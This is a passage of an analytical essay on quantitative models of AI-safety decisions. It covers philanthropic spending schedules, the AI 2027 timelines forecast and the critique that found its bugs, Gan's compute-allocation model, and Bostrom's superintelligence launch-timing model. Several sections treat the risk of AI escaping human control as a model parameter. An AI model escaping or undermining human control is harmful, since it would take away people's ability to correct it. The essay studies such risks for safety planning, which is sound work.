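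Trammell found the same division in his simplest settings, where patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing late. Even a slight difference in patience can produce it. Impatient funders also have what he calls a first-mover advantage, since they can use up their budgets and leave the patient to fund the later years. Following a patient schedule instead of a less patient one benefits a patient funder most when it has a small share of the money. As that share falls towards zero, the relative benefit grows without limit. Trammell also considers whether patient philanthropists should sometimes invest for centuries, until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth.

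That is a long way from spending 5% to 35% a year, but the models differ in more than the number of funders. In Trammell's model, the public good stays worth funding forever, and AGI never arrives to end the game. A funder who expects AGI within a few decades cannot wait for centuries, however many other donors there are. The gap between the two headline results is therefore weak evidence of how much the single-funder assumption matters.

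Cook defended the assumption by arguing that people who fund AI safety share a goal. He also doubted that their work does much to change how AI laboratories behave. Trammell's analysis shows that a shared goal is not enough to justify the assumption. Apart from some technicalities, several funders with the same discount rate follow the same schedule as a single funder would. But funders with the same goal may disagree about when AGI will arrive, which can have the same effect as a difference in patience. In the example, the impatient funder could be someone who sees only a 25% chance that the later spending will come in time.

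A donor with long timelines may have good reason to spend less now than a single-funder model recommends when most other donors have short ones. Whether this applies to a particular donor depends partly on whether others would fund a project that the donor turned down, and whether they would then have less to spend later.

### Readers who rejected the answer

One forum reader thought the finding that faster spending could add as much as 35% to the community's lifetime impact sounded like an easy win, but also small next to all the other mistakes the community was probably making. The reader also thought that lowering the bar for grants that far was clearly a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong, and asked, "but which part specifically?"

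Someone suggested that the reader might expect returns to fall to zero or below at much higher spending, rather than diminish gradually. The reader then proposed that the model was wrong to leave out the harm that lavish spending could do to effective altruism's reputation, and wrong to assume an endless supply of projects of declining quality, when funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile.

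Neither possibility can arise in the equations, where more spending always produces more research and influence. With a medium safety problem and a 2040 median, the recommended 12% of $4 billion is $480 million a year, at least four times what funders were spending. Under Cook's exponents, quadrupling the spending on each activity produces 52% more research and 32% more influence in that year. If worthwhile projects ran out at $120 million, the other $360 million would produce no additional research or influence.

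Cook and Corlouer had already written that funders lacked time to vet projects and had too few large projects with high returns. They considered making returns depend on past spending, so that a gradual increase in spending would achieve more than a sudden one. They left this out because it would have made the model harder to use and perhaps impossible to solve.

The reader rejected the model's answer before looking for a reason, and so at first trusted intuition over the model. If the discussion had stopped there, the reader would have counted any high spending rate as evidence against the model and could have learned nothing from it. Identifying a premise made it possible to investigate the disagreement. A grantmaker can ask what it would fund with four times the budget, and whether those projects are any good.

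The two premises also call for different responses. If good projects are scarce, a funder should spend some money creating more, and can raise its spending as they appear. If lavish spending drives away allies and donors, the funder may need to limit its spending rate even when good projects are plentiful. The readers identified a difference that might affect the program's answer, but nobody in the discussion reran the program with either change to see how much.

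Another reader wondered whether the alternate model was absurd because its heaviest crunching comes after the most likely year for AGI, but that result follows from the model's premises. A third reader suggested varying all the inputs together. This suggestion and a conversation Cook had with someone else led to the Monte Carlo simulation and its lower recommended rates. The suggestion appears to have changed Cook's numbers more than any of the objections did.

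### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They added a mathematical forecast of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast produces a timeline distribution, which most timing models need as an input, but it isn't a timing model itself because it doesn't include any decisions about how to spend resources.

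Two months later, a computational physicist examined the equations and code at length. The critic, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the curve that the forecasters used for AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs for it, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many doublings take

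4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the program still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

Lifland and his co-authors replied in full that December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This is reasonable, and it changes the result greatly. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. For a model starting at 15 nanoseconds to reach the same curve, the first doubling would have to take about 16 years, and the horizon would not become infinite for more than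 160 years. The code lets users change one input without the other, which produces meaningless results. Cook and Corlouer's test of serial research had a similar flaw, because one exponent controlled two things at once.

The critic found a clearer mistake by running the model backwards from 2025. The forecasters assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and their equation implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

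The cause was a bug. The research multiplier was supposed to rise from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrived. Halfway there, the program used the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which represents the speed-up itself:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting the bug delayed the median date by nine months. Both formulas fit the sentence "AI will gradually speed up research, from 1.1 times to 8.5 times", so a reader who saw only that sentence could not have known that the program used the wrong formula.

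Some other problems were in how the authors described their work. They had fitted a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The critic claimed that the write-up omitted those dates, then retracted this after the authors pointed to the table that contained them. A graph that the authors had shared widely also didn't come from the model. They later checked the graph's code and found another bug.

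### What the authors changed and what they defended

Lifland first replied on the day the critique appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He conceded several mistakes, offered titotal $500 for finding them, and wrote that the criticisms didn't significantly move his and Kokotajlo's overall median. He later edited the reply to say that they plausibly could do so. By December, the authors had corrected the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few they had found themselves. With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

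They kept the accelerating curve and now thought it had deserved more than the 45% weight they originally gave it. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The critic had shown that two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the 11 measurements about equally well, even though one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The authors agreed that many different curves fit the data. Inspecting the code had resolved the dispute about the research multiplier, but nobody had the evidence needed to choose between these curves.

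AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Its authors attributed the change mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo felt that the milestone was no more than five years away, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's later date. This is good evidence against the psychological version of the restatement charge, because he accepted a conclusion that he had not held before and did not find intuitive, but it doesn't show that the later date is more accurate.

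Lifland trusted the output less and moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for limitations and mistakes that nobody had found yet. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier forecast and was glad he had after the corrections.

The original forecast had less influence on its authors' opinions. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained their reasoning. Moving the story's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. The psychological version is largely right in this case, since the authors had their date before they built the model to justify it.

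### Mistakes in prose

These errors don't show that formal models contain more mistakes than prose does. Equations give critics more to check, and the number of mistakes people find depends on how hard they look. The AI 2027 write-up also contained a faulty argument in prose. It suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and gave this as a reason to expect accelerating progress.

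Suppose a company finishes one model seven months before its release and the next model one month before. If the releases are 12 months apart, the company finished the models 18 months apart. The improvement therefore took longer than the release dates suggest, so correcting for the delay makes recent progress look slower. As titotal pointed out, the effect on acceleration depends on how the delay changed over time. Finding this mistake required an example with dates, but no code. The authors removed the argument.

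Publishing the code doesn't ensure that anyone will find the bugs. According to titotal, the authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, yet the mistake in the research multiplier survived in a program only about 300 lines long. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had run the simulation and set the probability of the accelerating curve close to zero because it looked suspicious, but didn't see how strange the curve was and missed several of the other problems. Finding them took a specialist willing to write a critique almost as long as the original. Trammell only skimmed a more complicated model, so it may well contain errors that neither he nor Cook has noticed.

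Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, observed that the way to get such a careful critique is to publish the wrong answer at length and then listen. That worked for AI 2027 partly because the story became famous. Its critic, titotal, had planned to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course when it kept spreading, and by then had already seen people base life decisions on it. One forum reader compared AI 2027 to *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people cited to support austerity in Europe and that became much less convincing after others corrected a spreadsheet error. In both cases, others could correct the work because its calculations were open, but they did so only after it had influenced people.

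Readers also disagreed about what to use instead. One asked which less shoddy model people should base their decisions on. The critic advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agreed, but argued that nobody can identify such plans without at least a rough idea of how likely the possibilities are. In his December reply, he gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. A student who enrols because AGI seems too speculative to consider is in effect assuming that it is far away, but never states that assumption as a number that others could check.

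## Two 2026 models and the assumptions that reverse their answers

Two papers from 2026 include tables showing how their answers change with the inputs, whereas critics of AI 2027 had to rerun its code to find out which inputs drove the forecast. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where an AI laboratory should find extra computing power for safety research. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about how long people should wait before launching superintelligence. Plausible inputs can reverse both answers. Company accounts provide some evidence about one of the inputs that can reverse Gan's answer, but Bostrom's most important input is a judgment about whose lives count.

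### A laboratory with three uses for its chips

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of programmers and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory in the model gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

Call the three shares x, s and i, and let K be the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

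F′ = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) grows tenfold over the period because stronger models do research faster. The square root means that halving the research share slows progress by about 30%. Since compute keeps growing, the laboratory then finishes in month 22 instead of month 18.

Safety knowledge S grows at the rate

S′ = σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

where σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

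The monthly hazard is the chance that people permanently lose control of AI in a given month, if they haven't already. It equals

(h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger from each month spent at a given level of capability, because someone may misuse an AI model or the model may escape control. The term k(F) is the danger from each step up in capability, and it does not depend on how fast the step is. Safety knowledge reduces both terms by the same proportion.

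A regulator chooses the shares that minimize the total hazard, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might overtake the laboratory. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, a limit Gan calls the service budget. He values services at the square root of compute times model quality, so customers lose more with each additional unit of compute they give up.

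If customers supply all the extra safety compute at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5% to 14.8% within the budget, while the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%.

### Customers or capability research

Suppose the regulator wants slightly more safety compute than that. Taking it from customers leaves every capability on schedule, whereas taking it from capability research slows progress. Slower progress leaves more time to build up safety knowledge before each dangerous level, but it also prolongs the danger at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning matters more than the prolonged danger, so a percentage point of compute taken from research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

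Slowing research also hurts customers. Taking a point directly from customers lowers Gan's index of services by 0.39, while taking it from research lowers the index by 0.30 because better models arrive later. Taking it from research also delays the end of the takeoff, when the laboratory no longer needs capability research and can use those chips to serve customers. How much this delay hurts customers depends on the share they will get after the takeoff.

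Because research funding removes 25% more hazard, customers can lose up to 0.49 from it and it will still be the source with the smaller loss per unit of hazard removed. Late models account for 0.30 of that loss, which leaves 0.19 for the delayed end of the takeoff. The loss from that delay reaches 0.19 when finishing the takeoff would improve customers' services by 34%. Services scale with the square root of compute, so a 34% improvement takes 1.8 times as much compute, and 1.8 times 35.2% is 63.5%.

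The compute should therefore come from capability research if customers will get less than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, and from customers if they will get more. If all the freed chips can serve customers, their share rises to 95%, so the compute should come from them. If none can, their share stays at 45%, so it should come from capability research. Gan finds hints of both possibilities in Anthropic's stock-market filing, where the company reports more demand than it could meet but warns that it might be left with infrastructure unsuited to its needs.

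A laboratory should be less willing to slow down when customers gain a lot from its finishing, which is easy to guess without a model. Less obviously, in the model a delay loses more value if the freed chips reach customers gradually, over 6 to 24 months after the takeoff, even though gradual arrival seems to make finishing less valuable. Finishing a month late postpones every later stage of the expansion by a month, and the later stages are worth more because total compute is still growing.

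### Where the risk figures come from

Gan took his main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the chance of losing control was 75% at full speed and 40% if developers had to make a case that their systems were safe. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and chose σ to match. With this σ, each month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later danger.

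The best schedule he found that takes compute only from customers lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. This is not evidence that safety research works, because the calculation starts from someone's judgment that it works well. The same method would give 43% if the pause had lowered the risk to 30%, and 58% if the pause had lowered it only to 50%.

The risk figure also depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff. Gan tried a version in which the danger continues afterwards at its final level and declines only as safety knowledge grows. In that version, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves a 99% risk, compared with 58% in the baseline.

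The 63.5% threshold is much more stable, and stays the same whether the full-speed risk is 75% or 25%, provided a pause would reduce the hazard in the same proportion. If the hazard is lower by the same factor everywhere, both sources can achieve less by that factor, so research keeps its 25% advantage. Two people whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of three can therefore agree about who should pay to reduce it. Even if the danger continues after the takeoff, the threshold rises only to 65.8%.

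### What moves the threshold

The table shows the effect of changing one input. The other inputs stay at their baseline values unless Gan has to refit them to the same risk judgments. A threshold above 95% means capability research is the cheaper source even if customers can use every freed chip.

| Input | Values tried | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 9, 18, 36 months | 60.6%, 63.5%, 60.9% |
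| Productivity of safety research | a tenth, a quarter, twice the baseline | 38.2%, 54.3%, 65.2% |
| Learning that needs no dedicated compute | 50%, 75%, 90% | 63.5%, 75.2%, 116.0% |
| Share of compute in capability research | 35%, 50%, 65% | 46.6%, 63.5%, 97.4% |
| Service budget | 11.5%, 34.5%, 69.1% | 63.5%, 106.5%, 436.4% |
| Exponent on the value of services | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 239.9%, 63.5%, 42.9%, 36.5% |

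The length of the takeoff hardly affects the threshold, because a longer takeoff increases the loss from slowing research and also makes customers give up services for longer. This is partly because Gan sets the budget as a percentage of the services customers would receive during the takeoff, so a longer takeoff allows a larger total sacrifice. A regulator with a fixed total budget could use up a smaller percentage of those services in a long takeoff, and smaller percentages lower the threshold.

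The size of the safety budget is a policy choice, and it has to be set before Gan's model can be used to decide who should give up compute for safety. Once the budget passes about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers can use all the freed chips, because by then customers have so little compute that losing more hurts them badly.

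The exponent has the largest effect. With an exponent of 0.25, capability research should bear the loss even if every freed chip can serve customers. With 0.75, customers should bear it even if no freed chip can serve them. Gan used the square root because it gives diminishing returns and allows an explicit formula for the best shares. Cotton-Barratt chose a logarithm for similar reasons, and much of that model's result also depended on the choice.

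Gan cites estimates that when the price of language-model output falls by 1%, demand rises in the short run by slightly more than 1%. If the price equals what the last unit is worth to customers, an exponent of η implies that demand rises by 1/(1 − η) percent, which is 2% for the square root and 4% for an exponent of 0.75. Under that assumption, the estimates imply an exponent close to zero, and at 0.1 the threshold is nearly 60,000%. Customers may respond more strongly in the long run, but the short-run evidence favours slowing capability research, whatever happens to the freed chips.

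### Checking the research share against company accounts

The share of compute in capability research can also reverse the answer. If it is above 64%, slowing research is the better source of compute even when customers can use all the freed chips, because a laboratory that already devotes most of its compute to research loses little speed when it gives up a percentage point of it. This threshold is close to 63.5% only by coincidence, since the 64% describes research before the takeoff ends and the 63.5% describes customers afterwards.

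Gan compares the 64% with estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on the 2026 accounts, extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

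The 73% also includes free users, the company's internal use of its models and some safety work. If these account for at least nine percentage points, the true research share could be below 64%, and Gan accepts that the accounts don't rule this out. The figures measure spending in dollars rather than chips.

The 64% flip point also depends on the other inputs. Gan varied the research share while holding the exponent at one half and the budget at 11.5%, and a higher exponent would raise the flip point. Even an exact measurement of the research share would therefore not settle the question for someone who thinks the exponent is 0.75. For now, the evidence on demand and the evidence on spending happen to agree, which makes the case for slowing research stronger than either would alone.

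### Safety early or safety late

The schedule that lowers the risk to 51% starts by giving safety research more than a third of all compute, then cuts that share in steps to 5% halfway up the capability scale. A constant share that imposes the same loss on customers leaves a risk of 58%, so better timing alone lowers the risk by nearly seven percentage points.

Gan proves that under his baseline assumptions the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls over time, as long as neither share is at a limit. Knowledge acquired early protects against all the danger still to come, and a given share of compute becomes more valuable to customers as the laboratory gets more chips and better models. Together these effects lower the ratio by at least 10% a month.

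In the growth models of the economist Charles Jones and of Leopold Aschenbrenner, as Gan describes them, effort shifts the other way, towards safety, as society gets richer. Three of Gan's assumptions explain the difference.

His service budget weights each unit on the service index equally, whenever customers receive it. If value grows with the square root of compute, doubling total compute raises the value of a fixed customer share by 41%, so taking compute from customers sacrifices more value as the laboratory grows. If value levelled off faster than a logarithm, growth would make a fixed share less valuable, which would favour later safety work, as in the growth models.

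Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, so new safety knowledge has less risk left to reduce as time passes. In Aschenbrenner's model, production keeps creating risk.

Finally, learning in the model depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A 5% share therefore yields as much knowledge per month at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning, even though it is eight times as much compute by then. This would be right if studying a stronger AI took proportionally more compute. If more compute produced more knowledge, waiting would be less of a disadvantage.

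If Gan's other numbers are kept, dropping either the assumption about when danger ends or the one about shares slows the fall in the ratio but doesn't reverse it. Changing the exponent that sets how quickly services lose value can invalidate his proof that the ratio falls, because whether it rises or falls then also depends on how the customer share changes. The exponent therefore affects both who should pay for safety and when.

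The contrast is smaller in absolute compute than in shares. The safety share falls to 5% around month 15, but total compute has grown almost sixfold by then, so safety research has only somewhat less compute than it started with.

A regulator might have to set the shares before knowing how safety research works, so Gan tested fixed shares on 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed shares for that version. In the other three, it fell short by up to 5.9 points. In this exercise, the regulator could have avoided the largest loss by knowing whether safety work speeds up capability, which few people would have identified as the crucial question without the calculation. The loss would have been just as large if the regulator had known only how productive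 safety research is, though that might seem more important.

### An ending that rewards delay

Gan also worked through a case with a faulty ending, which he calls the reference reset. During the takeoff, customers can use as much compute as the laboratory gives them. After the takeoff, their share returns to 45%, even though the laboratory no longer needs capability research and has chips to spare.

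If the regulator may change the shares once, the best plan in this case lowers the risk to 38.6%, compared with 52.1% under the best such plan when customers keep the freed chips. The reset plan puts 34% of compute into safety until the laboratory is halfway up the capability scale, then cuts research to 2% and gives customers 93%. The laboratory finishes in month 27.6, almost ten months late.

Customers' loss from the early safety work alone is nearly twice the service budget. But until the laboratory finishes, customers receive about twice the share they will get afterwards, so in the calculation they gain from the delay. This gain offsets almost half the loss and brings the plan within budget. The extra safety depends on the odd assumption that customers' opportunities change after the takeoff, and it disappears when they stay the same.

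A reader who saw only the 38.6% could take it as a strong argument for slowing capability research. The error resembles the one Trammell found in Cook's model, where the result depended on the unit of money. In both cases, the modeller had to specify something that a verbal argument leaves open, and a choice that looked harmless changed the result. One warning sign was that when Gan allowed the research share to fall to 0.5%, the plan used the full 12 months of delay, as it would if delay were a benefit in itself.

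### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

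(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

so at any risk below 97%. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The timing model adds the possibility of waiting. Safety research lowers the risk in the meantime, but people die of other causes. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and k the rate at which the risk P falls. Solving Bostrom's model gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

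P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

or immediately if it is already lower. Another year of waiting spares roughly a fraction k × P of people from dying in a failed launch. It also costs the lives of about 2.5% of those who would have survived. The best date is when the two are equal. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that happens at a risk of about 19%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
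|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years where this one gives 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model reported the error in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula above confirms the correction.

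The formula also implies that a society following the model would eventually launch. Another reader worried that it never would, because people who decided to wait three years would redo the calculation a year later for the people alive then, and again decide to wait three years. But the risk at which they should launch is the same every year, and the actual risk would have fallen during that first year, so they would decide to wait only two more.

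### Which inputs change the launch date

Making the assumed 1,400-year life much longer barely changes the wait before launch in the simple timing model. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. Someone who dies while waiting and someone who dies in a failed launch lose the same long life, so its length nearly cancels out. One of Bostrom's readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million or a billion years would have given an immediate launch for all but extreme inputs. Bostrom answered that his later models don't behave that way.

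The present death rate matters much more. With an initial risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, halving the death rate lengthens the wait from 8 months to 6.6 years. This supports readers who complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to other ways of extending life. He modelled a sharp fall in mortality as a separate scenario, but did not estimate how likely medicine was to achieve it without superintelligence. In reply to a comment about cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival), he agreed that progress there or in longevity medicine would justify a later launch.

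The effect of a discount rate is less predictable. The table shows how long it is best to wait at three discount rates, for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Life after launch no better | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If superintelligence only lengthens life, an impatient person cares less about the extra centuries and more about not dying soon, so a higher discount rate favours waiting. If it also makes life much better, the impatient person wants that improvement sooner. A verbal argument that mentioned only one of these effects would sound convincing but could be wrong about whether impatience favours waiting.

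### Pauses that match the assumed schedule

Bostrom summarizes his paper's practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause briefly before launching it fully. This advice comes from a longer model in which the speed of safety progress changes. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the actual system, and in most of Bostrom's scenarios the risk then falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that.

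Bostrom calculated the best pause for eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk. Of the 44 cases in which some pause is best, 32 have a pause of 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the times at which he assumed safety progress would slow. The charge that the model restates its assumptions is largely correct here. The calculation shows that people should pause while safety research is going unusually well and launch when it slows, but the length of the pause comes from the assumed schedule. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of progress once researchers have the real system to study, but no data on how long it would last.

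Bostrom also considers a case in which nobody knows the initial risk and periodic safety tests give some information about it. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, yet it makes people better off by his measure. Tests allow a system that keeps passing to launch early, instead of waiting long enough to guard against the worst possibilities. The average risk at launch is therefore not enough to judge whether a testing programme has worked.

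### Counting only people alive today

All these calculations leave out future generations. A commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. The commenter pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence that governments do care about the future. Both agreed that most people give future generations some weight, but less than they give people alive today.

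Even a moderate weight on future generations makes a large difference. The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table also calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

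The reader also reported that every launch in the table moved back by at least four years. That minimum has little to do with AI. About 2.5% of people die each year, so giving up a tenth of life expectancy allows a delay of about four years even if the delay makes the launch no safer. A better test is to assign a value to all future generations and solve for the best date again, as the next table does for the same case. The table gives that value relative to the long lives that people now alive would gain from a successful launch, and assumes that only a failed launch can destroy the future.

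| Value of future generations | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 months | 19% |
| equal to people now alive | 7 years | 9% |
| 10 times as great | 28 years | 1% |
| 100 times as great | 56 years | 0.06% |

Bostrom's answer for this case therefore depends heavily on the value premise. Even if all future generations together count only as much as the present one, the wait grows from months to years. If they count ten times as much, half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

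The opposite premise doesn't settle the launch date either. For someone who cares only about future generations, individual deaths during the wait don't count against waiting, but the risk that another catastrophe destroys humanity first does. The yearly chance of such a catastrophe therefore replaces the death rate in the launch rule. If that chance is 0.1%, the best wait is 29 years, and at 1% it is 8 years. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Damon Binder that has a similar trade-off between background risk and the risk of launching. The ethical premise determines which danger of waiting matters, but people can still disagree about how large that danger is.

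A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how much the premise leaves out. Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A reader pointed out that his simplest calculation then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as the certainty of killing 97% of people. Most people would find certainly killing 97% monstrous, and anyone who cares about the future should think a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, since survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish deliberately killing people from letting technological progress continue.

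Other objections concern outcomes the model has no parameter for. One reader argued that a partly successful launch could leave most people permanently at the mercy of whoever controls the AI, which might be worse than death. Another doubted that everyone would get access to the new medicine. Häggström objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argued that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He called the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. Häggström's objection would stand whatever the discount rate or the speed of safety progress, because he disputes whether a planner who maximises life expectancy should make this decision at all.

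## Checking the inputs against later events

Most inputs to timing models are claims about money, dates and the returns to research. Later events can contradict some of these, though they could not settle whose lives Bostrom's calculation should count. Cook and Corlouer's spending model, published in October 2022, is a good one to check because they listed their inputs and gave a source or reason for most of them.

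### Which inputs anyone can check

Some inputs are measurable now, including a funder's capital, its yearly spending, and the share of a laboratory's computing power that goes to capability research. The computing share can reverse Gan's advice. Even measurable figures can be hard to establish. Cook and Corlouer give two figures, in different parts of their appendix, for past spending on AI risk by Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder in this area. One is $157 million and the other is $243.5 million, about 10% and 16% of what it had spent on all causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed 15% for the movement as a whole.

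Later events will reveal other inputs, such as the growth of funding, the arrival date of AGI and how quickly research goes out of date. Cook's central guess that research goes out of date at 3% a year implies that 89% of the useful safety research from 2022 is still useful in 2026. At 20% a year, the top of his range, only 45% would be. A survey of researchers could already distinguish between these rates.

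The success curve may never be observed, because AGI will arrive once, at one level of preparedness, and have one outcome. Suppose someone thinks two curves are equally likely, and one gives an 80% chance of success at the level of preparedness reached, while the other gives 40%. After a success, that person should favour the first curve by two to one. The outcome is weak evidence about the curve's height at that level and very little evidence about its slope, which matters much more for the best spending schedule.

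Cook and Corlouer tell users to set aside worlds where AGI goes well or badly whatever anyone does, and to enter a curve only for worlds where research makes a difference. Even if AGI clearly goes well, users won't be able to tell whether research made the difference or it would have gone well anyway. A bad outcome might leave nobody to record it. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and if that happens, nobody will be left to score their forecasts.

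The curve's steepness depends on the unit of preparedness, which nobody can measure. The steepness recommended in the appendix is 0.15, but the main results for a medium safety problem use 0.10. Using 0.15 would cut the extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance from 22 units to about 15. Observations can't show which value is better until somebody defines the unit.

### The missing $17 billion

Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as available to effective altruism. They attributed $17 billion of it to Sam Bankman-Fried, $8.2 billion to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the rest to other donors. The failure of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, left $15.3 billion, or 47% of the original total. If 15% of the money goes to AI risk, that share falls from $4.8 billion, which they entered as $4 billion, to $2.3 billion.

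When they halved the starting money, the score fell from 0.317 to 0.219, which shows roughly how much a loss of this size matters. A funder with almost no money still scores 0.031 because past research also counts toward the score, so the loss removes about a third of what the money contributed.

The test doesn't show how the funder should change its spending schedule. Richer funders spend a larger share of their money in this model, so a funder with half the money should probably spend a smaller share. How much smaller is unclear, because Cook and Corlouer published a schedule for only one reduced budget, a tenth of the original. Even if the share stayed at 12%, the yearly budget would fall from $480 million to $240 million.

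Bankman-Fried's fortune also accounts for most of the assumed growth rate of 20% a year. Without his money, growth since 2015 is about 7% a year. The introduction to the same work already gave reason to doubt the assumed rate, because it cites an estimate of $46 billion for the end of 2021. If the estimates are comparable, the movement had lost 30% of its wealth in less than a year, whereas the model assumes that its funder's wealth grows by 20% a year.

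The corrected figures for starting money and growth both fall within Cook's ranges, so the ranges did better than his central values. But the headline schedules used only the central values.

The equations work with any starting sum, so an incorrect one is not evidence against them. But the collapse is evidence against the structural assumption that unspent money grows smoothly. In the main model, unlike the later Monte Carlo version, a funder can't lose money on its savings, so the model omits one reason to spend early, which is that a later loss wouldn't undo research already paid for.

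### A forecast that moved

Cook and Corlouer used the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) as a guide to when AGI will arrive. Well over a thousand people have now entered forecasts on it. The table shows how the combined forecast has changed.

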